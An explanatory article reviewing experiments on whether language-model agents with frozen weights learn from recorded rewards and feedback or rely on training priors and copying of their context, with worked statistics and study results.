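# Whether language-model agents learn from environment feedback or rely on fixed behavioural priors

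## What would it mean for an agent with frozen weights to learn from feedback?

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and receives the environment's response to each. The environment can be a web browser, a programmer's terminal, a game or a simulated laboratory. The agent's weights (the numerical parameters set in training) usually stay fixed while it works. Still, when an agent fails, reads the error message and does better on the next attempt, users and researchers tend to say that it learned from experience. It may have, but an agent can also improve, or fail to improve, because it follows habits from training or copies text from its input, and which of these happened can't be determined from a log of its actions. This matters because anyone who tries to correct an agent with test results, error messages or penalties assumes that the feedback affects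 its next decision.

### The loop and its parts

In an invented example, an agent has to find an invoice in a company's records. It can use two commands, `search` and `list`, and the environment returns a score of 1 if a command finds the invoice and 0 if it does not. The model reads the task and writes a `search` command, which finds nothing and scores 0. The model then reads the task again, followed by its command and the result, and writes the next command. It might search again in slightly different words or try `list`.

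The software around the model is the harness (some papers call it a scaffold). It builds the prompt, runs the model's actions and records the results. The context is the text that the model reads before its next action, including the record of earlier actions and outcomes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small agents that repeat failed calls, writes one turn of the loop as

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

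where C is the context, a the action, o the observation that the environment returns, and ⊕ means appending to the transcript. According to the paper, almost every agent framework carries out this formula literally. A failed command therefore stays in the context word for word, directly before the message that it failed.

The other terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. For a language-model agent, the situation is the context, so the policy is the model's distribution over next actions given that context. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. Environment feedback is anything the agent receives after an action, and the reward is the part that rates the outcome, as a number or a verdict. In the invoice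 case, "no results" is feedback and the 0 is the reward. Many real settings provide feedback but no reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which applies these terms to agents that click on web pages and call tools, notes that the reward function in such settings may be unknown or unverifiable during training.

### Learning with and without new weights

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by changing its weights, θ. It searches for the θ that maximises the expected value of R(τ), the total reward of a trajectory τ, when the agent acts on its policy. The weight changes make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and they persist after the episode ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that the reinforcement-learning model suits language-model agents quite well. An agent with frozen weights still goes through the loop of action,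 new state and reward, but without the step that adjusts θ.

The context can still change, and the same θ can give different probabilities after a longer transcript. When the content of the context changes the model's behaviour, researchers call this in-context learning. The change ends when the harness clears the context, unless the harness keeps a copy in a memory and puts it into later prompts. In-context reinforcement learning is the narrower case in which actions become more likely after high rewards and less likely after low ones. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with ordinary in-context learning, where someone else supplies examples of right answers. In the reinforcement case, the model has to produce its own answers and find out from the rewards which were good.

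### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Suppose the invoice agent searches again after its failure. It may be following its behavioural prior, the tendencies the model acquired in training. If training made `search` its usual first choice, the agent will search again regardless of what the last search returned. It can still appear to improve. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 probability of success, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed, and a chart of the best score so far rises even though the policy never changes.

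The agent may be copying what is in its context. Training teaches language models to continue a text consistently with what came before, so after a command appears four times in the record, the model may become more likely to issue it again, whether or not it worked. Repeating an action or solution already in the context is called replay. Copying can also raise scores, because the record shows the model which commands exist and how to write them.

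If the agent instead learns from outcomes, the zero after `search` should make it less likely to search again. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for in-context learning in general, between a reasoner that accumulates evidence and a pattern-matcher that copies recent tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

An experimenter can distinguish the accounts by editing the record the model sees and observing what it writes next. For example, a model whose training favours `search` could be given a fixed history in which four `search` commands scored 0 and two `list` commands scored 1.

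| The record the model reads | If it follows its prior | If it copies | If it learns from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | `search` | `search`, the more frequent command | `list` |
| Rewards swapped | `search`, as before | `search`, as before | `search` |
| Rewards removed | `search`, as before | `search`, as before | loses its reason to prefer `list` |
| Whole record removed | `search`, as before | falls back on the prior | falls back on the prior |

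With swapped rewards, all three accounts predict the same command, so a single run in that condition can't distinguish them. The evidence comes from how the agent's command changes between reward conditions. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests for such changes in programming and science tasks by flipping, randomising or removing the recorded rewards while leaving the actions unchanged. A real agent may also combine the three, in which case experiments can estimate the size of each effect but can't give a clear yes or no.

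### An older dispute about labels

The disagreement predates most of today's agents. Around 2022, a common way to get a language model to do a task without further training was to show it demonstrations, such as sixteen film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review without a label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what happened when the correct labels were replaced with random ones. It used up to 26 datasets and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each run in two ways, one of which predicted the label directly. Scores mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the task's inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the real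 answer options with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. The models seem to have used the demonstrations to learn what kind of text to expect and which answers were available, but to have relied on their training to match inputs to answers.

Min and colleagues thought that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their results suggest that the models learned no new task if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples, but the models did learn if it includes adapting to the inputs, the answer options and the format. There were also some large exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases.

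Random labels are a rather weak test of learning in the strict sense. They don't support any particular rule, so even a good learner might fall back on what it already believed. Flipped labels consistently support the opposite rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples but kept the original answers for scoring, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell to chance level but no lower. Large models were also much better than small ones at following the examples when the labels were "foo" and "bar", where knowing the words didn't help.

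Nearly all current agents run on models with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues found that this training made models better at learning the "foo" and "bar" labels but worse at following flipped ones. With every label flipped, Google's PaLM fell to 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

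Model size only partly explains whether a model can learn flipped labels in context. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot override what labels mean, and *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually lowered performance significantly. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on a group of contextual-understanding tasks. How firmly training has tied a label to its meaning in a given task probably matters too.

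A theory from the same period makes the label results less puzzling. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form, which they call its concept. In biographies, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name. To predict the next word well, a model in training has to work out which concept governs the document. Shown "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it does the same and continues with "Polish". In symbols,

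p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each concept implies a prediction, and the model weights that prediction by how probable the concept is given the prompt. If the concepts differ enough to tell apart, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one as the number of examples grows, so the right concept eventually determines the answer.

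If this is roughly what happens, learning is compatible with a fixed prior, because the model uses evidence in the context to select among concepts it acquired in training. The inputs are evidence too, which may be why random labels did so little harm. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, but in-context learning failed on prompts from concepts outside those five. The proof concerns an ideal predictor under stated assumptions and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

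### A perfect learner can look stuck

Bayesian inference also shows why persistence alone is poor evidence of a fixed prior. In the invoice example, `search` is habit A and `list` is habit B. The agent's belief about how often A succeeds is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Each success adds 1 to a, each failure adds 1 to b, and the estimated success rate is the mean, a/(a + b). The agent starts with Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9. An agent that began with no opinion, Beta(1, 1), would hold this belief after 17 successes and one failure. The invoice agent's estimate for B is fixed at 0.5, and it always chooses the habit with the higher estimate.

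Now A stops working altogether. After n failures in a row, the agent's estimate for A is 18/(20 + n), which is 0.72 after five failures, 0.6 after ten and 0.5 after sixteen. The agent therefore needs 17 straight failures before it prefers B. An observer who saw only the choices would watch the same command fail 17 times and might well conclude that the agent was following a fixed habit, even though it updated correctly after every failure. If it had started from Beta(2, 1), the belief after a single success, its estimate would have been 0.5 after one failure and 0.4 after two, and it would have switched after the second. An agent that also valued information would keep trying A for longer, because B's value is already known and A's is still uncertain.

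*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief from its weight. Suppose two observers start with no opinion about a coin, and one sees it tossed twice while the other sees it tossed forty times. If half the tosses come up heads in each case, both observers put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.5. One more head raises the first observer's estimate to 0.60 but the second's only to 0.51.

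Experiments give mixed results on whether language models hold beliefs with roughly the right weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed open models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the error came from their starting point, since every model favoured heads before it saw any flips. The fit was closest when the researchers gave older flips slightly less weight. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) also found that models discounted older evidence, to very different degrees. If the agent above did this by shrinking both tallies by a tenth before each new result, it would switch after ten failures instead of 17.

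In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often updated too little on the evidence, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. How the evidence is presented also matters. Li and colleagues found that nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters treated 64 coin tosses as if there were 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them, and as if there were 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. This suggests that a harness could make an agent persist with a failing approach for more or less time just by summarising its failures instead of listing them.

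Writing out the working narrows the gap considerably. When the models in that experiment first wrote out the counts, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise found that models without reasoning generally violate Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models computed the correct beliefs exactly in problems with an exact solution. When they could run code, the reasoning models came close in harder problems. But an agent still has to act on its estimate, and Samanta and colleagues found that better inference about a hidden quantity did not reliably lead to better predictions of its consequences.

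## How can an experiment separate learning from habit and copying?

The harness controls what a language model reads before each action, so an experimenter can give the same model the same decision hundreds of times and change one thing in its record. Nobody can do that with a person or an animal. Most of the designs below rely on this, and the results of several are hard to interpret without a second design.

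### Changing the rewards and nothing else

A reward intervention keeps the recorded actions the same and changes only their rewards, as in the invoice example. A full test uses four versions of the record, with true, flipped, random and missing rewards. To flip a reward r, Kwon and colleagues replace it with r_max − r + r_min, which turns 0.9 into 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model chooses its next action many times after reading each version, and many times with no record.

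If the model learns from rewards, it should choose the well-rewarded action most often when rewards are true and least often when they are flipped. If it makes the same choices in all four versions, the rewards had no detectable effect. If those choices also match the runs without a record, this suggests that the model relied on its prior. If they differ from those runs, the model took something else from the record, such as an action to copy or the format of a valid command.

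Replacing rewards with random values breaks the link between action and outcome but leaves the record looking normal, while removing the rewards also changes the form of the text. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), which argues that language models learn from rewards in context, includes a version with every reward set to 0. This makes every attempt look like a failure, which might itself push a model to change course. Performance fell when the reward was absent. The paper plots the best score so far, which cannot fall, so the evidence is in the gaps between the curves rather than their upward slope.

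### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses between actions A and B, and in past trials A earned high rewards and B low ones. The model picks A in 50% of runs when it sees no history, 75% when it sees the history without rewards, 80% when it sees the true rewards, and 70% when the rewards are flipped.

Seeing the history adds 25 points, raising the result from 50% to 75%. Changing the sign of the reward makes a 10-point difference, between 80% and 70%. This model responds to the rewards, but it mostly copies. Someone who compared only the first and third conditions might credit the rewards with the whole 30-point rise from 50% to 80%, when they added only five points to the effect of the history alone.

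Whether these gaps are real depends on the number of runs. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the gap between two proportions p and q with n runs each, is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

For rates of 80% and 70% with 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0016 + 0.0021), or about 6.1 percentage points. The 10-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, less than the roughly two that researchers usually require.

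| Comparison | Gap | Standard errors, 100 runs each | Standard errors, 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| History without rewards vs no history | 25 points | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| True vs flipped rewards | 10 points | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| True rewards vs history without rewards | 5 points | 0.8 | 2.7 |

An experiment with 100 runs per condition would therefore detect the copying but probably miss the learning. For an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 runs per condition. It would need about 1,100 per condition to have the same chance of detecting the 5-point gap.

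The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on the same task aren't independent evidence about tasks in general. Kwon and colleagues averaged three runs per task in each condition, then compared the conditions across 40 tasks. They didn't average over tasks first, because that would hide the variation between tasks and make the results look too precise. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, their 95% interval for true against random rewards extended 7 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could have missed an effect like the 5-point one above.

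### Histories that accumulate, stay fixed or come from elsewhere

An agent's history grows as it works. An experiment can reproduce this by giving the agent either true or altered rewards from the start and letting it build its own record. But altered rewards may change the agent's second action, which changes the record before its third. After a few attempts, the conditions may then differ in actions as well as rewards.

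Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, ran a test of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid and earns 1 if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole. With a history of 100 episodes, it averaged 0.66 when the rewards were true and 0 when they were random. It also averaged 0 with no history. True rewards therefore helped the process as a whole, but some of the difference may come from having a good route to copy. The agent with true rewards found a successful route during training and kept repeating it, while the agent with random rewards never reached the goal, so its history contained no such route.

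To isolate the effect of rewards, Kwon and colleagues drew five attempts from a model that had seen no history, then put the same five into every reward condition. Any difference between conditions must then come from the reward text. A fixed history can't show whether rewards would have guided the agent towards better attempts later, so this design works best alongside one in which the agent builds its own history.

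Another of Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger's games shows why either design needs the no-history baseline. In Taxi, where an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, GPT-4o averaged −569 with no earlier history, −697 with true rewards and −808 with random ones. The accumulated experience made it worse overall, even with true rewards. Without the baseline, the higher score with true rewards than with random ones would suggest that the true rewards had taught it something.

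The experimenter can also give the model a history from another run. If feedback steers an agent towards useful attempts, the record of a long run with rewards should help a fresh copy of the model more than an equal number of attempts sampled without feedback. If both help equally, the long run's attempts were no more useful to the model than plain samples. Giving the model a record from a different task tests whether it benefits merely from seeing text of the right form.

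*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a similar scrambled control, which pairs each decision with context from a different event. The text is just as complex but no longer relevant to the right action. The paper also includes a control that has no access to the decisive information and draws actions at the frequencies the agent showed on each family of tasks. An agent with well-chosen habits could match this control, so only a better score shows that the agent uses its context.

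Research on animal learning uses a stricter version of random rewards called a yoked design, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. When one dog presses to end a shock, for example, the shock also ends for its partner. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this design to two copies of a language model. Both copies receive the same rewards in the same order, but the rewards depend on only one copy's answers. That experiment studies training, which changes the model's weights. For a frozen agent, an experimenter could paste the reward sequence from one run into the record of another. Unlike independent random draws, this would preserve trends such as scores that rise over time.

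### Taking away the prior, or paying against it

Actions usually have names that create expectations about their results. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured the effect of such names with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. The three arms had payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the control condition, the arms had random names such as "f4tjo5", so a preference for the best arm had to come from its payoffs. In other conditions, the arms were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matching their payoffs or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

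Each model's score is its normalised regret, which is the reward it lost by not always choosing the best arm, divided by the most it could have lost. Always choosing the best arm scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and choosing at random scores 0.5 on average. The table gives the range of scores across three framings of the problem (an explicit bandit, a farm and clothing recommendations), with payoffs that never varied.

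| Model | Random names | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |

With random names, Gemini and Qwen did about as well as UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that scored 0.15. This is good evidence that they learned from payoffs, at least in a problem where trying each arm once reveals everything. With the names swapped, Qwen did far worse than chance, and in the clothing version OLMo chose the worst arm every time.

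OLMo may still have responded to its rewards. If an arm called "Highest" pays 25, an agent that relies on the name has no reason to try the others, because the name implies that they pay less. The models explored much more when the same kinds of arms paid negative amounts, so the payoffs did affect their choices.

Swapping names is one way to build an environment that rewards what the model would not do by default. The experimenter first runs the model with no outcomes in its context to find its default strategy, which in the invoice example might be `search` in 90% of runs. The experimenter then makes `list` the rewarded command and lets the agent work. A lasting switch to `list` is strong evidence of learning, because the prior and copying from a record full of `search` commands both favour `search`. An agent that doesn't switch may have ignored the feedback, needed more of it, or never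 tried `list`. It may also be unable to use `list` properly, but telling a separate copy of the model which command is rewarded helps to rule that out.

### A world of symbols

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task in which agents can't rely on prior knowledge of the items. An agent moves one cell at a time over a grid that it can't see as a whole, trying to activate a goal item. Some cells hold items, and the agent can activate an item only after activating the items it depends on. If the items had ordinary names, an agent might guess that pasta and tomato sauce come before tomato pasta, so the researchers gave them random four-character names such as D7UX. They avoided names like A, B and C because those might also suggest an order.

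They then needed a way to identify mistakes without assuming one correct strategy. At each step, their method works out which destinations could be useful:

- If no known item is ready to activate, the agent has to explore, so the useful destinations are the unvisited cells next to cells it has visited.
- If the goal is ready and the agent knows where it is, the agent should go there.
- If other known items are ready and no unvisited cells remain, the agent should go to one of those items.
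- If other known items are ready and there are still unvisited cells, either kind of destination is acceptable.

A move that doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination counts as an error. That rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. The method therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last made progress:

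S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the path, e is the number of crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. When several destinations are useful, a move that raises the score S is an error. Suppose the agent steps from a central cell to the one above, returns, then steps to the one below and returns. The score stays at 0 until the second return, which is the first error because it is the agent's third visit to the centre. An agent can therefore check a dead end and come back without penalty.

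Depending on the situation, the method counts an error against exploration, against exploitation (the use of what the agent has already found) or against both. Across 13 models, success rates were closely related to the logarithm of the exploration error rate, with an R² of 0.947. For exploitation errors, R² was 0.006. The relationship with exploration errors follows partly from the task, because an agent that doesn't explore can't find the items it needs. Among the best models, which reached the goal every time, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for the goal through known cells, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new cells on the way.

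The most useful result for separating these explanations came from Park and colleagues, who changed the harness to add a summary of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and items ready to activate. The agent had already received all of this information in earlier observations. With the summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Many of the original failures apparently occurred because the agents did not retrieve or organise feedback, but an observer could easily have mistaken them for a fixed habit of wandering.

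Restoring meaningful names had mixed effects. On four cooking maps, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, though it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so GPT-4.1 went from three successes to nine.

No model could have known in advance where D7UX was, so an agent can succeed on these maps only by using environment feedback. It doesn't need to learn from rewards, which is a narrower skill, because it is told its goal at the start and never has to discover which kind of action is rewarded. With random names, it can still rely on general habits, such as searching a maze systematically.

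### Shifts, doses and reference learners

A learner should change its behaviour when the rewards change. The simplest test rewards A, then switches the reward to B without telling the agent, and measures how quickly the agent follows. But an agent's choices may also drift as a session grows longer. Suppose an agent chooses A in 90% of turns before the switch and 60% afterwards. If its choice of A falls to 70% in an identical session without the switch, the reward change accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) controls for drift by saving a session and resuming it in separate branches, one of which keeps the old rewards. Ye then randomly swaps the labels of paired branches to check how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

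A dose-response test varies how many outcomes the model sees before it chooses. The experimenter prepares records with, for example, 1, 4 and 16 tries of action A, once with all successes and once with all failures. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior estimates A's success rate at 0.67, 0.83 and 0.94 after 1, 4 and 16 successes, and at 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 after the same numbers of failures. A model that copies becomes more likely to choose A in both cases, because A appears more often in the longer records. A model that follows its prior chooses A equally often whatever the record shows.

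A single curve is much less informative. *Reward Is Enough* reports that performance fell when the history was short, which would happen whether the model was learning or copying. The range tested also has to be wide enough, because the invoice agent that needed 17 failures to switch would show no change in a test that stopped at 16. Austin and colleagues varied the size of the reward instead. They forced the model to choose the arm with the attractive name first, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then moved to another arm.

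These curves need a standard of comparison, because even a good learner makes mistakes while it gathers information. UCB1 is a common choice. In its usual form it picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far and n the number of times it has tried that arm. The second term is large for neglected arms, so the algorithm returns to them occasionally. It never sees the names, which makes it a good reference for an agent that might be reading too much into them.

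Similar final scores don't show that two agents learned in similar ways. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger compared GPT-4o, which had 100 episodes, with three conventional reinforcement-learning algorithms that trained for 100,000. In Frozen Lake, the algorithms averaged 0.61 to 0.67, close to GPT-4o's 0.66. But their episodes lasted about 35 steps, while GPT-4o's lasted 6.4, close to the six steps of the shortest route. The ice is supposed to be slippery, and if it slowed the algorithms that much, GPT-4o's near-direct routes would be unlikely to score so well. GPT-4o and the algorithms may therefore have been tested under different settings.

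In blackjack, GPT-4o averaged a reward of 0.20 per hand, and the best of the algorithms averaged 0.04. Over 100 hands, this gap is about 1.2 standard errors. Even perfect play usually loses slightly at blackjack in the long run, so GPT-4o was probably lucky.

### Confounds

A task can't show an effect of feedback if the model solves it in every run or in none, because the scores tie. Such ties matter especially when researchers sort tasks into categories. Kwon and colleagues call a task reward-sensitive only if true rewards beat no history, random rewards and flipped rewards, so a tie with random or flipped rewards counts as insensitivity. If rewards did nothing and scores never tied, true rewards would still give the highest score by chance in roughly a third to a half of the tasks that improved. A much lower share would suggest that many scores were tied, and would be weak evidence about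 the rewards.

The rewards may contain too little information. If ten failed attempts all score 0, the model has no reason to prefer one to another. Flipping the rewards turns every 0 into a 1, which still doesn't distinguish the attempts, and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. A fair test needs records with both good and bad outcomes, and it should report how far apart their scores are.

An item's position in the context can matter more than its score, as Kwon and colleagues found when they moved a good attempt to the end of the record without changing its reward. In any run that improves, good attempts tend to come last, so a preference for recent text will look like a preference for high rewards. Shuffling the order for each run avoids this problem. Austin and colleagues shuffled the arms in the prompt, and Ye varied the order of the tools between sessions.

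The output format can also prevent a model from using what it has read. Kwon and colleagues asked for only code in the programming tasks and a single unexplained action in the science tasks. Models weigh evidence much better when they first write out the counts, so a null result from an answer-only prompt may not apply to an agent that reasons before it acts. Giving a model the same record with and without written reasoning would show how much the format matters.

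Learning is hardest to separate from habit when an agent never tries the better action. The agent then has no evidence that the action is better, so its persistence tells us little about how it would respond to such evidence. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested exploration (trying actions to gather evidence) separately from exploitation (using the evidence available), and found that reasoning models showed the most promise at exploitation. An experimenter can also separate the two by giving the agent a record that already includes both actions and their outcomes. If the agent then chooses well, its earlier failure was in exploration.

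## Does the reward recorded in the context change what the model does?

Kwon and colleagues used all four versions of the reward intervention and found that the recorded rewards had very little effect on what the model did. Other researchers have reported large effects. In one study, agents that saw the results of their experiments made 53% more discoveries than agents that relied on their training. Some of these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect, and others changed more than the reward, so the results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest.

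### Programming and science tasks

Kwon and colleagues used MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a similar set of Python problems, in which the reward is the share of automatic tests a program passes. They also used ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent does school science experiments by typing commands such as "move to kitchen". The agent earns points for progress and can lose 100 points for a serious mistake.

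In the main experiment, the agent built its own history. Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model, worked on 40 tasks from each set, with 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each science task. It scored clearly higher with true rewards than with no history. But random rewards and missing rewards produced almost the same improvement, and even with flipped rewards it scored well above its no-history level. This happened in ScienceWorld even though the prompt included instructions to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid repeating low-scoring ones. Llama-3.1-8B also did about equally well in ScienceWorld with true, flipped and random rewards.

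Kwon and colleagues then compared the final scores under true rewards with those under random and missing rewards. None of the six differences was statistically significant. On HumanEval+, for example, scores with true rewards were 0.5 percentage points higher than with random rewards and 3.7 points higher than with none. A useful effect is still possible, since the 95% interval for the 3.7-point difference runs from −5.6 to +13.0, and Kwon and colleagues don't treat their results as proof that the effect is zero. They report no significance test for flipped rewards, which produced slightly lower scores than true rewards on both programming sets.

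### Fourteen pairs out of 360

Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with the same five attempts in every reward condition. They gave 30 problems from each programming set to six models: Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. This gave 360 model-problem pairs, with each score averaged over 15 programs. In 213 pairs, the model scored no higher with the true-reward history than with no history. In the other 147, true rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14.

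Fourteen is fewer than chance would produce even if the rewards had no effect. Without ties, true rewards would come first by chance in a third of the 147 improving pairs, or 49, if the history itself reliably improves scores. If the history does nothing either, the share would be (1/4) ÷ (1/2), or one half, which is about 74 pairs. The actual count is about six standard deviations below 49.

Ties are the most likely explanation. If rewards had no effect, 14 wins would imply that only 28 to 42 pairs had a clear winner and that more than 100 had a tie for the highest score. Programming problems easily produce ties. If a model solves a problem in 14 of 15 runs with no history and in all 15 with any history, it scores 1 under true, random and flipped rewards. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini accounted for 76 of the 147 improvements, which fits this explanation if their scores were already close to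 the maximum.

The share of reward-sensitive tasks also depends heavily on the experiment's design. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the experiment in which histories accumulated, half of the improving MBPP+ tasks were reward-sensitive. Chance alone could produce a share that high. A better test would compare true rewards with flipped ones on each task and leave out the ties. If rewards have no effect, each should give the better result about equally often.

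### How much a reward changes copying

Kwon and colleagues got a more sensitive measure by looking at what the model copied. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B a record of ten attempts at a programming problem and followed the best and the worst of them. For each, they calculated

Δ = log p(attempt | full record) − log p(attempt | record without that attempt)

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. A positive Δ means that the model is more likely to write the program because it has seen it. At 0.416, each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely on average.

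| What the record contains | Δ for the worst attempt | Δ for the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |
| True rewards, with this attempt moved to the end | 0.466 | 0.239 |

Seeing an attempt made the model more likely to write it again, even without a reward, and the effect was stronger for the worst attempt than for the best. This may be because the model already tended to write programs like the best one, which left less room for an increase. The rewards also affected the model, since true rewards shifted both likelihoods in the direction that learning predicts, and flipping an attempt's reward shifted them the opposite way.

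Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward has about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. They divided the largest change from adding rewards, 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, by 0.416, the effect of showing the attempt without rewards. But the full effect of a reward is arguably the difference between the results with a true reward and with a flipped one. This difference is 0.114 for the worst attempt, or 27% of 0.416, and 0.028 for the best, or 17% of 0.162. By this measure, showing the attempt still has about four to six times the effect of the reward.

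The recorded rewards also had little effect on how often the model's programs matched one of the ten attempts. With no history, 16.3% of the programs happened to match. The share rose to 34.3% when the model saw the attempts without rewards, and was 30.5% when it saw them with true rewards. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the share only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction left it at about 30%.

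The attempt's position had a much clearer effect than its reward. The model reproduced the best attempt in 3.0% of its outputs when the attempt had its true reward and in 1.6% when the reward was flipped. Moving the attempt to the end of the record, with its true reward, raised the rate to 13.2%. With 500 outputs per condition, the difference from flipping the reward is about 1.5 standard errors, and the difference from moving the attempt is about six. The paper's appendix gives different figures for two of these conditions, 2.4% with the flipped reward and 14.9% at the end, so the small reward effect is especially uncertain.

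However, recency can't fully explain the copying. A model that simply copied the latest text should copy bad attempts as readily as good ones, but moving the worst attempt to the end raised the rate at which it was copied only from 2.5% to 3.2%. The model may have favoured the best attempt because of its high reward, or because the program looked right to it. Moving the best attempt to the end and flipping its reward could separate these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues don't report that condition.

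### Scrambled attempts and attempts at other tasks

If the rewards contribute so little to the improvement, something else in the history must produce most of it. To find out what, Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten past attempts from various sources and measured its average score.

| Source of the ten attempts | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled with no history | 0.250 | −32.5 |
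| A full run with true rewards | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The full run, with the middle of each attempt shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The full run, with pieces of attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| A different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions, or random code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Attempts from a full run with rewards were no more useful than plain samples, and in ScienceWorld they seem to have been less useful. This is evidence against the idea that rewards steered the agent towards attempts worth learning from.

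Shuffled and spliced attempts worked as well as intact ones, although most of the spliced programs wouldn't run. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt and not on its meaning, much as Min and colleagues found for random labels. That conclusion seems too strong, because a shuffled program still contains all of its lines. In the paper's example of splicing, both programs calculate Bell numbers, a sequence from combinatorics, and the broken result still contains the right method and most of the formulas. A model that understands code could repair it. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the steps in the right order, but their content may still matter.

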